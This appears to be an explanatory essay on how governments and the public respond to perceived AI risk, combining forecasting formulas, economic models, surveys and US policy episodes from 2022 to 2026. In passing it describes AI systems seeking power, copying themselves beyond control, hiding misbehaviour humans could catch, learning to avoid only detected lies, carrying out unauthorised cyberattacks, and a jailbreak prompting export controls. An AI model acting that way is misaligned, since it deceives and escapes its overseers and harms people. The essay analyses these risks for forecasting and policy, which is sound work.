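# How far the evidence of 2022 to 2026 can predict society's response to AI risk

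## What is a risk response function, and why do forecasts need one?

A risk response function is a rule for how much caution or regulation follows from a given level of perceived danger, other things equal. In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), it describes how governments, companies and the public behave as they come to believe that AI could do great harm. Forecasts need this function because the size of the danger depends partly on that behaviour. If societies slow down, regulate or spend heavily on safety once the risk becomes visible, a catastrophe is less likely than a forecast based on the technology alone would suggest.

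Many forecasts assume some reaction of this kind, often without putting a number on it. The direct evidence for a number covers only about four years, starting with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which set off a wide debate about whether AI threatens human survival. What a forecaster can learn from those years depends on what they want to measure.

### Correction as one step among several

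A common way to forecast catastrophe is to break it into steps and multiply their probabilities. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six, all set before 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand their strategic situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
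3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

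Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. The product of these probabilities was about 5%, and by May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Society's reaction matters most in the step from a trillion dollars of damage to permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith calls this reaction "correction", meaning that people notice what a system is doing and stop it. Some corrections would be easy, as when a laboratory sees that its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. A system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to stop. Because the argument multiplies the probabilities of its steps, halving the chance that correction fails also halves the total probability, from 5% to 2.5%.

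The reaction could also come earlier. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) sort the ways humanity might survive into four stories. In the "cultural plateau" story, humanity bans the research before AI systems become extremely powerful. They consider accidents a more promising route to such a ban than careful reflection. This is a claim about a response function because it describes what kind of event moves people and how far.

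A response function lets the probability that society fails to correct course change with what people have seen, whereas a fixed probability averages over very different futures. Suppose that half of the possible futures contain loud early warnings and half contain none, and that society fails to correct course in 20% of the first group and 60% of the second. The average, 40%, is a fair summary until a warning arrives. After that, the forecaster needs the 20% figure.

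### The formula

The simplest response function is a straight line:

R = a + bP + cZ

R is the response, which can stand for binding rules (laws, orders and other enforceable requirements), money spent on safety, or the share of the danger that precautions remove. The choice matters because legislative activity, such as holding hearings, may not remove any danger. P is perceived risk, the danger that decision-makers and the public believe AI poses. The constant a is the caution that would exist even if nobody saw any special danger in AI, for instance because ordinary product-liability law also applies to software. Z covers politics and all other influences on the response, including which party governs, rivalry between countries, lobbying and the state of the economy. The coefficient c is the strength of those influences.

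The remaining term, b, is the extra response that each extra unit of perceived risk produces when Z is held constant. Forecasts need this term most. If b is zero, society's response doesn't change with the risk it perceives, and the fixed probability was right after all. The straight line is a simplification, and the slope may change at levels of danger nobody has yet experienced.

P can be higher or lower than the actual danger, and much of the pessimism about warnings concerns that gap. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe that could prompt preventive action. Carlsmith uses the term only for misbehaviour by weaker AI systems that people catch and correct. He quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who thought in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people "presumably or hopefully won't plough ahead" with systems that keep failing. Carlsmith thinks relying on this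 is overoptimistic, and his reasons concern different parts of the formula.

One is that more capable systems can better predict which behaviour humans will catch. Visible misbehaviour may then become rarer, and P may fall, while the underlying problem remains. Another is that some developers will continue anyway, because they estimate the risk lower than others do (a low P) or accept more of it for profit or power (a low b). He also points out that recognising a problem is different from solving it. Training that penalises an AI system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that humans detect. R, counted in rules or in effort, would then rise without reducing the hazard. So even a perfect estimate of b would tell a forecaster only how perception leads to response. The forecaster also has to know how danger becomes visible and whether the precautions work.

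Estimating b is difficult because a model can be calibrated even when b is not identified. Calibrating a model means choosing its numbers so that its output matches observed behaviour. A quantity is identified if the available data, measured without error, would fit only one value of it. Suppose that, leaving Z aside, perceived risk in a country stands at 4 on a ten-point scale and the response at 2 on some index. A line with a = 2 and b = 0 passes exactly through that point, and so does a line with a = 0 and b = 0.5. Doubling perceived risk changes nothing on the first line but doubles the response on the second. A better survey would not show which line is right. That would take an observation at a different level of perceived risk, and it would work only if politics had not shifted in the meantime.

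### What b does to a ten-year forecast

Suppose that each year AI has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe if it hasn't already caused one. This yearly chance is the hazard rate, and the 3% is illustrative. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 0.97^10, or about 0.737, so the ten-year risk is about 26.3%.

Now suppose an event at the end of year three raises perceived risk by one unit. Let R be the share of the hazard that the response removes, and set a and c to zero. If b is 0.5, the hazard falls to 1.5% for the remaining seven years. The chance of survival becomes 0.97³ × 0.985⁷ = 0.821, so the ten-year risk drops to 17.9%. If b is 0.9, the hazard falls to 0.3% and the ten-year risk to 10.6%. The last column of the table shows the same responses arriving three years later.

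| Response | Ten-year risk if it starts after year 3 | Ten-year risk if it starts after year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0) | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| Hazard halved (b = 0.5) | 17.9% | 21.6% |
| Hazard cut by 90% (b = 0.9) | 10.6% | 17.7% |

Two forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore produce risk estimates that differ by a factor of about two and a half because they disagree about b. Delay matters nearly as much, since a 90% cut after year six leaves about the same risk as a halving after year three. No response that begins after year three, however strong, can remove the 8.7% risk that has built up by then.

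The example simplifies by treating the response as a single step down. In practice, a successful precaution may calm people and so weaken support for keeping it.

### Where modellers have found a response

System dynamics is a method for modelling feedback loops like this one. It represents a process as stocks, flows between them and adjustable parameters, then simulates how the whole develops. In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built a system dynamics model of AI governance with three layers. The "reality" layer holds the technical and market forces that drive AI development. It feeds a "perception" layer of present and future harms, which feeds a "response" layer, where industry influence, activism and public concern shape regulation. Regulation then affects the reality layer by holding back the growth of capabilities. The model replaces the formula's b with a long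 chain of steps from incident to rule, most of which weaken the response somewhat and add some delay. The team also allows for steps that amplify the response, since the public may overreact to an incident or politicians may go further than voters ask.

The team also built a much smaller model of one self-reinforcing process, which it calls capacity, and a limiter that reacts to it. Growth stops only if the gap between capacity and limiter turns into new limits faster than capacity accelerates. The simplest equations with this behaviour are

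K′ = g(K − L) and L′ = h(K − L),

where K is capacity, L is the limiter, the prime marks a rate of change, g is the speed at which capacity accelerates and h is the speed of the reaction. The gap K − L then grows at the rate g − h. If h is below g, capacity grows exponentially; if they are equal, it grows in a straight line; if h is above g, it levels off. In these equations the level at which it settles is very sensitive to the margin. With h at twice g, capacity rises by one more initial gap before it stops. With h only 10% above g, it rises by ten. A reaction can pass the test for stopping growth and still stop it far too late.

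This work tries to describe what societies do, but the team says that the model encodes its members' beliefs about causes, not measurements, and that they reconsidered the logic whenever a simulation produced an outcome they found implausible. Every quantity runs on a scale from 0 to 1. The model represents headline incidents as a smooth "incident rate", although real incidents happen singly and unpredictably, so it is poorly suited to studying how people react to a shock. The team lacked the time and tools for a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the parameters systematically to see how much the output depends on them. It regards the diagram as the main product and the simulation as a consistency check, which seems reasonable. But because the team calibrated the model to its own expectations, a forecaster who cited the output as evidence about society would be arguing in a circle.

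Economists have mostly taken a different route, and work out the response that a rational decision-maker would choose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, imagine a planner in charge of a society whose technology level, A, grows steadily. The planner chooses x, the share of potential consumption that people actually enjoy. The rest goes to safety, through bans on risky production or through services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

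δ = δ̄ A^α x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, α is positive because technology adds danger, and β is larger than both α and 1, so that sacrifices can outrun the danger, though with diminishing returns. Once the planner starts to make sacrifices, the best policy satisfies

β δ v = C^(1−γ).

Here C is consumption, v is the value of civilisation's future, and γ measures how quickly the enjoyment from extra consumption declines as consumption grows. The left side is the damage from a proportional rise in x, and the right side is the enjoyment it brings. If γ is above 1, the right side shrinks as people get richer, so the planner tolerates less hazard. As a society grows richer, it moves from accepting each risky technology as it comes to paying for safety, so the hazard rises and then falls. Economists call this path a Kuznets curve, a term they also use for pollution that rises and then falls with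 prosperity.

The illustrative run of the model starts in 1949 and sets today's hazard at 0.1% a year. In this run, the hazard begins to fall about 25 years from now, and civilisation's chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. The growth and preference parameters take standard values from macroeconomics, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the hazard parameters partly "for clarity in illustration".

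The planner in the model does respond to danger. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's values (β = 2, γ = 1.5) and v held fixed, doubling δ̄ leads a planner who is already making sacrifices to cut x by about 24%, so the hazard rises by only 15% instead of doubling. But this planner always knows the true hazard, so perceived risk always equals actual risk, and no lobby or election influences the policy. The model therefore describes what societies ought to do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the effect of policy in their results depends on its being optimal, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley which argues that actual policy is far from optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) keep the planner in the revised version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, and conclude that the growth rate of technology that minimises risk is typically above zero.

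*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the other well-known economic estimate, estimates what society should spend. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much a purely selfish population would pay. The optimal ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the size of the risk, and the value of a remaining life in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at around 10 million dollars, or roughly 180 years of consumption per person. With cautious figures for the other two, Jones gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

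In his full model, if spending could remove half of a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, the best course is to spend 15.8% of gross domestic product (GDP) every year. The best level of spending is 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, 23.2% if it is 2%, and zero if it is 0.1%. These figures trace out a response function that is flat at first, then steep, then less steep. Because the parameters are very uncertain, Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because they combined a low risk with ineffective precautions.

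This would fail badly as a prediction. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a post about a 2025 paper by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also finds that very large spending would be rational, and puts actual spending at "close to zero dollars". A theory without the planner can come closer to actual behaviour. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competing firms that pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. They understand the danger, so a low b can arise without ignorance or error. Still, this result follows from assumptions about incentives rather than from a record of what firms did.

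Jones does offer one piece of observed behaviour, from the Covid-19 pandemic. By his account, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though he sees little sign that 4% was the right amount. He notes that many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as high as that mortality risk, yet it has drawn almost no spending. The spending figures fit two explanations equally well. Officials and the public may believe the AI risk is far smaller than those experts do, in which case P is low and b could still be large. Or they may accept the experts' estimate but react less to a danger that has not yet killed anyone they know, in which case b is low.

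## How many separate observations do the four years contain?

Between November 2022 and December 2026, at least ten episodes changed either how dangerous AI looked or what governments did about it. The familiar description of these years is therefore incomplete. It lists one shock, one US election and no serious incident, where "serious" means that AI kills at least 50 people or does at least 100 billion dollars of damage. But few of the episodes help to estimate b, the extra response per unit of perceived risk, because in most of them politics or some other influence changed at the same time.

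In the spring of 2026, as is typical of the period, several influences shaped a single policy decision. In April the developer Anthropic launched Mythos, a model that alarmed officials in Washington and Brussels. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* credits Mythos with turning the administration back towards oversight. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, who sees the US in a race with China, then warned him that voluntary vetting would work like a licensing regime, according to a report relayed in Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed an order that lets developers submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Alarm, lobbying and rivalry with China all shaped the order,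 and one order can't show how much each contributed.

Events close in date can also look more connected than they are. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on audits and incident reporting for the largest AI models, on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A simple chronology would pair the two events, but Congress rarely drafts such a bill in two days, so work on it probably began before the disclosure. A bulletin from the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) covers the disclosure alongside a one-year moratorium on data-centre permits in New York and the first major amendment to the European Union's AI Act.

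The causes were even harder to separate by the congressional elections of November 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports an exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, and attributes this unease to both data-centre construction and a series of AI-enabled hacks. Voters also passed more than 30 local restrictions on data centres, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*, though some of them may have been thinking about electricity bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how an espionage scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia contributed that month to a push in Congress for tighter export controls.

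Researchers have studied the earliest episodes more closely. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys from before and after ChatGPT's release. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) followed the debate in Sweden, where a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development had a prominent local advocate.

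| Date | Change in perceived risk | Response that followed | What else changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | ChatGPT makes AI widely visible | Federal AI bills rise from 88 (2022) to 181 (2023) | Several rival AI products appear | Hatz and colleagues |
| Mar 2023 | Open letter calls for a pause | Wide debate about extinction | Critics ask for a focus on present harms | Bruinsma and colleagues |
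| Oct–Nov 2023 | Concern has grown over the year | Biden's executive order; UK AI Safety Summit | State AI bills multiply | Hatz and colleagues |
| Mar 2024 | No single alarm | European Parliament passes the AI Act | Draft dates from 2021 | Bruinsma and colleagues |
| Jan 2025 | No single alarm | Trump revokes Biden's order | New president | Platformer |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | No single alarm | Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws, 99–1; Trump orders challenges to them | Industry seeks one national rule | Broadband Breakfast |
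| Apr–Jun 2026 | Mythos alarms officials | Order creates voluntary review | Lobbying; rivalry with China | PPC Land; Fortune |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face hack | Incident disclosure joins Democrats' oversight plans | New York moratorium; EU amendment | Faegre Drinker; Lau and colleagues |
| 3 Nov 2026 | Two-thirds of voters expect net harm | Over 30 local data-centre limits pass | Democrats win Congress | NDTV Profit; IBTimes Australia |
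| Nov 2026 | Nvidia scandal raises fears about China | New rule on renting restricted chips; House AI safety caucus | Democrats prepare to take over Congress | Lau and colleagues |

These ten rows contain far fewer than ten separate observations of b. The first three probably share a cause, since the pause letter, the summit and Biden's order all followed the attention that ChatGPT drew. In 2025 the response changed without any comparable change in perceived risk, so those rows help estimate c, the strength of politics, but provide almost no information about b. The European law was being prepared before ChatGPT existed, and the Nvidia scandal concerned spying rather than anything an AI system did. By a generous count, that leaves three separate increases in perceived risk: ChatGPT, Mythos and the July hack. The last two came about three months apart under the same government.

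### The ChatGPT shock

Of the three, ChatGPT has the clearest measurement, largely because Hatz and colleagues had already surveyed 524 elected officials of US counties, municipalities and townships in the spring of 2022. A year later they put the same questions to a new sample of 504. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI had risen from 56% to 74%. It rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Sampling error alone doesn't explain the overall rise of 18 points, which would have a margin of error of about six points either way if both waves were simple random samples.

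Hatz and colleagues say that they cannot rule out other simultaneous influences. Between the two waves, the public also got GPT-4, the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and chatbots from Microsoft and Google, and the pause letter appeared. The 18-point increase therefore reflects a whole year of events, of which ChatGPT was the largest. Because the two samples contained different people, the surveys also can't show whether any individual official changed their mind. The increase was bigger among Republicans, but the difference between the parties' increases was not statistically significant in the regression.

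Besides the doubling of federal bills, state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, a 440% increase on the year before. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and only 14 of the 191 became law that year. VCU RISE, a research institute at Virginia Commonwealth University, reports that none of the AI bills introduced in Congress in 2023 and 2024 passed. It also counts only 132 state bills for 2023, so sources differ even on the number of proposals. A forecaster would conclude that the response doubled if R is defined as federal bills introduced, but that there was no response if R is defined as federal statutes.

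P has a similar problem. ChatGPT made AI much more visible without making it much more dangerous. OpenAI built it on a kind of language model that software developers could already use, and gave the public a free chat window. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the launch as a media event that blurred the line between product release and spectacle. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited open English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after the launch. Attention to AI rose tenfold, and articles associated AI more closely with danger, although the study makes no formal claim that ChatGPT caused the change in language.

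The officials, then, were mostly responding to salience, meaning how much attention an issue gets. Their other answers fit this reading. Although the officials had become keener on regulation in general, Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in their support for any specific policy, or in what they expected AI to do to jobs, surveillance, democracy or the chance of a great-power war.

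The fit isn't perfect. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023. The apparent stability of the specific answers could also hide a moderate shift in expectations, because each official saw only some of those questions (five of the fifteen on policies, for instance), while everyone answered the general question about regulation.

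Evidence from the wider public weakly supports salience. The sociologist Jason Jeffrey Jones asked Americans every week from 2020 to 2022 whether they supported developing AI (*Support for AI Development*, 2024). In April 2022 the average answer was 4.48 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. In a new survey he began two years later, the average was about one point above neutral. The wording had changed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign that ChatGPT had turned people against AI.

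The estimate of b depends on which measure of P a forecaster picks. If P is the share of officials who expect a bad outcome by 2100, it rose by 20 points while support for regulation rose by 18, so b is 18/20, or 0.9. If P is press coverage, b is 18 points per tenfold increase. If P is the set of specific harms that officials expect, it hardly changed, so b is either very large or undefined. These three results come from the same year of data but imply very different reactions to the next alarm.

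Society's response to AI risk may also affect how people perceive that risk. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research in which news coverage of generative AI spiked with policy debates as well as with technical breakthroughs. When headlines about a proposed law raise concern, the proposal has caused some of the concern it appears to be a response to.

### Why 48 months are not 48 observations

Monthly data would add few separate observations, because public concern in one month is usually close to concern in the month before. Monthly polls and counts of bills would supply 48 data points over the four years, but each would mostly repeat the last one.

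A standard formula shows how much this costs. Suppose each month's value has a correlation of r with the previous month's, r² with the value two months earlier, r³ with the one before that, and so on. For n independent observations with variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/n. Correlation between the months multiplies that variance by approximately

1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r)/(1 − r),

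because errors in neighbouring months tend to point the same way and no longer cancel. The average is therefore only as precise as one taken from

n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent observations. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size, and *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) gives the same approximation. With n = 48 and r = 0.9, it is 48 × 0.1/1.9, or about 2.5. The approximation treats the record as long. A version for short records, which appears in *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), a paper on simulating fluids, gives 3.1.

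The value 0.9 is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. At r = 0.5 the 48 months count as 16 separate observations, and at 0.95 as little more than one. Polling daily instead of monthly reduces the error from interviewing too few people, but it doesn't add separate observations. A monthly correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a daily one of about 0.9965, and with that value the formula again gives 2.5 for 1,440 days.

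Jason Jones's newer survey, for example, has questioned 11 Americans a day since April 2024, and by the end of May 2026 it had produced 766 daily estimates of support for further AI development. In an analysis he labels speculative, Jones summarises these estimates with two straight lines. Support rose by about 0.4 points a year until April 2025 and then fell by about one point a year, on a scale from −3 to +3. A researcher trying to explain why opinion turned therefore has only one turning point to study, despite the 766 estimates. The difference between the parties had also changed by then, as average support among Republicans overtook support among Democrats in December 2024, a month after the presidential election.

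The effective sample size is somewhat larger for a correlation between two series. If each month's value has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous month's in both series, 48 months are worth about five independent pairs, by the formula that *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) applies to weather records. With five pairs, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.88 to pass the usual significance test. As the month-to-month correlation approaches 1, the two series become, in that paper's words, "essentially a single observation".

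Dividing the record by place has a similar limit, because people in all fifty US states saw the same ChatGPT launch and read about the same hacks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026. Connecticut's governor signed a broad new AI law the same year. Perceived risk was presumably similar in both states, so the contrast mainly reflects differences in local politics. It would be evidence about b only if an alarm had struck one state but not the other.

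### Trends that rise together

The formula for effective sample size assumes that a series fluctuates around a fixed average. Many of the series forecasters would like to compare have instead been rising, which makes comparing them even less informative. VCU RISE counted 132 state AI bills in 2023 and 470 in 2024, and a trade association counted 1,134 in 2025. The correlation between those three numbers and the calendar year is 0.98. Anything else that grew steadily over the period will therefore correlate almost perfectly with the number of bills, whether or not the two are related.

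The statistician Udny Yule described this problem in 1926. The national death rate and the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England had both fallen for decades, and their correlation was about 0.95. *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) quotes him calling the correlation "simply sheer nonsense".

Unrelated series can appear correlated even without steady trends. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random step, so the series has no fixed direction. The correlation between two independent walks is near zero on average, but *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) reports a variance of 0.2405, or a standard deviation of about 0.49. For 48 independent pairs of observations, the standard deviation would be about 0.15. A correlation of 0.5 between perceived risk and regulation would therefore be strong evidence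 if the observations were independent, but quite ordinary if the two series were random walks. A longer record of random walks wouldn't narrow the spread. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) describes simulations of 1,000 unrelated pairs of walks in which a measure designed to detect relationships of any shape also produced substantial values.

The usual fix is to compare changes instead of levels, by checking whether the response jumped when perceived risk jumped. This removes the shared trend, but it makes most of the data uninformative, because nearly all monthly changes are small and noisy. The result then depends on a few large jumps, of which the one after ChatGPT's release is the biggest and best measured.

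For a single jump, the formula R = a + bP + cZ becomes

ΔR = bΔP + cΔZ,

where Δ stands for the change from before to after. The constant a drops out, but one equation remains with two unknowns, b and c. Even if Z had stood still, the jump would give only the average slope between two levels of perceived risk, with no information about what happens above them.

Suppose, for illustration, that perceived risk among local officials rose from 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale while support for regulation rose from 56% to 74%. A straight line through those two points predicts 92% support at level 6 and an impossible 110% at level 7, so the true relationship can't stay linear. Different curves fit both points exactly. If each further step persuades the same fraction of the remaining non-supporters, support reaches 85% at level 6 and 91% at level 7. If everyone open to persuasion has already moved, support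 stays at 74% however much perceived risk rises.

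## Can the effect of politics be separated from the effect of risk?

For US federal policy, nobody can yet separate the effect of politics from the effect of risk with much confidence. AI became far more capable between 2024 and 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that two years earlier people knew AI mainly for simple tasks such as looking up information and generating images. The leading models now solve complex problems in many steps, and some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

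Federal policy loosened for much of that time. Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, and in December 2025 ordered challenges to state AI laws. The government's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff cite the new name in *How New Issues Become Polarized* as one sign of a shift in federal policy.

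This record could mean that governments don't grow more cautious as AI becomes more dangerous. It could also mean that they do, but that a new president's different priorities outweighed that caution. The change of president is a possible confounder, a factor that influences both perceived risk and the response and so distorts the apparent link between them. It changed policy directly, and it may also have changed how dangerous AI seemed to officials and to voters who take their cues from a party. Republicans' new lead in support for AI after the election is consistent with that.

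### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster scores perceived risk and the response on simple scales and has two observations. Under the old administration, perceived risk is 1 and the response is 6. Under the new one, perceived risk has risen to 2 and the response has fallen to 3. Let Z be 0 for the old administration and 1 for the new one. The formula R = a + bP + cZ then gives

3 − 6 = b(2 − 1) + c(1 − 0), or b + c = −3.

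Any pair of numbers that adds up to −3 fits the record perfectly. The table shows three such pairs and what each predicts if perceived risk later rises to 4 under the new administration.

| Effect of risk (b) | Effect of the new administration (c) | Interpretation | Predicted response at risk 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | Risk makes no difference | 3 |
| 2 | −5 | Risk raises caution, but politics outweighs it | 7 |
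| −3 | 0 | Risk itself reduces caution | −3, in practice none |

A government that thinks AI is dangerous because it is powerful may hurry to get it before a rival does, so the last row is less odd than it looks.

A third observation under the new administration would determine which row is correct. If perceived risk rises to 4 and the response to 5, c does not affect the change from the second observation to the third, because the administration is the same in both. The response and perceived risk each rose by 2, so b = 1 and therefore c = −4. A forecaster who ignored politics and fitted one straight line to all three points would get a slope of about −0.14. This would wrongly suggest that perceived risk slightly reduces the response, when in this example each point of perceived risk raises the response by a full point.

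The result holds only if nothing else changed between the second and third observations. Suppose some other influence moved the response by w. Then 2 = 2b + w, so b = 1 − w/2. This makes b 0 if weaker industry lobbying added 2 points to the response, and 2 if growing rivalry with China took 2 points away. One unmeasured influence of moderate size can therefore restore most of the original uncertainty.

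The formula also assumes that a new administration shifts the response by the same amount at every level of risk. But administrations may differ in how strongly they react to risk. In that case, the third observation gives the slope only for the new administration. The old administration's slope remains unknown, because a line of any slope can pass through its single data point.

### The same president, before and after Mythos

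The closest real case to the third observation is from spring 2026. In March the White House published a legislative framework for AI. According to AP, the White House called on Congress to protect children, prevent a surge in electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use the technology. None of these aims concerns catastrophe. In April Anthropic launched Mythos, which alarmed officials, and on 2 June Trump signed the order on voluntary review before release.

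Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards that the company had released to the public that week. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) calls the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

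The apparent trigger was a "jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safeguards. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites reports that a US company had warned senior officials about the jailbreak. The fear was that users could use the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

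Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that reply. But even if it was right about the danger, the directive is still evidence about b, because officials would have reacted strongly to a danger they had overestimated.

The directive lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department exempted a group of trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models.

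So an administration that had spent 2025 removing AI rules imposed a binding one within about three months of a framework that did not address catastrophic risk. Because the president was the same throughout, this is the best evidence in the US federal record that b is above zero.

There is also a political explanation. Officials may have been more willing to act against Anthropic because they were already in a dispute with it. The Pentagon had moved in March to designate the company a supply-chain risk after contract talks failed, and Anthropic had sued.

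The administration's treatment of OpenAI suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given 25 million dollars to Leading the Future, a funding network that favours light regulation, according to NDTV Profit. Yet the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model at first to partners the government had approved. Alarm about what such models could do explains both cases better than a feud with one company does. Politics may still explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI only a request, or OpenAI may have cooperated because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

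The response is also hard to quantify because the directive was short-lived. If the second observation in the worked example (risk 2, response 3) represents March, and Mythos raised perceived risk to 4, a forecaster might score the response at 4 after the voluntary order of 2 June, 8 on the day of the directive, and 5 once the controls had ended but Anthropic's promises remained. These scores give values for b of 0.5, 2.5 and 1. The estimate therefore varies fivefold within one month, depending on when the forecaster measures the response.

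The case also doesn't cover every kind of danger. One of the letter's two legal grounds was a rule meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. An administration that reacts quickly to foreign hackers might react slowly to the risk that an AI system escapes its developers' control.

Officials could move so fast partly because they reinterpreted powers they already had, which required no new law. Mayer Brown notes that the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and that a bill to give it authority over remote access was still pending in Congress. Reinterpreting existing powers lets officials respond within days, but the response is also easy to challenge. A customer with employees in Canada had already sued to overturn the directive.

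### States under different parties

Comparing US states governed by different parties could yield an estimate of c. It would reveal little about b directly, because people in every state follow much the same AI news, but an estimate of c would be nearly as useful. In the worked example b + c = −3, so a forecaster who knew that c was −4 would also know that b was 1.

The survey by Jacobson and colleagues comes close to the ideal comparison. In it, 129 state legislators from 44 states answered questions about AI between late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Given two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the one that called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over the one that stressed its benefits. The parties also didn't differ significantly on whether to start regulating now. But despite their similar levels of concern, 67% of Democrats preferred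 formal government regulation to looser forms of oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans.

That gap is a rough estimate of c for state legislators. Only about 2% of those invited took part, roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error on the gap would be about 17 points either way. A sample this small could also have missed a real difference in concern.

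Votes on actual bills show a smaller effect. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examines more than 1,700 legislators' votes on the final passage of AI bills between 2019 and 2022. On consumer protection bills, its model estimates that a Democrat had a 99.8% chance of voting yes and a Republican 84%. On other AI bills, mostly about economic development, the paper found no clear party difference. A gap of 16 points matters little when large majorities of both parties vote yes, but bills that reach a final vote usually already have enough support to pass.

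The effect of party on whether a state adopts AI laws at all is less certain. Parinandi and colleagues found that states where Democrats controlled the whole government were more likely to adopt them, but the evidence was weak, significant only at the 10% level. The governor's party and the state's vote for Trump made no significant difference. Jacobson and colleagues cite the same study as showing that party control does not appear to explain adoption. Higher unemployment and inflation were associated with fewer AI laws, so a drop in new laws during an economic downturn could be mistaken for a fall in concern about AI.

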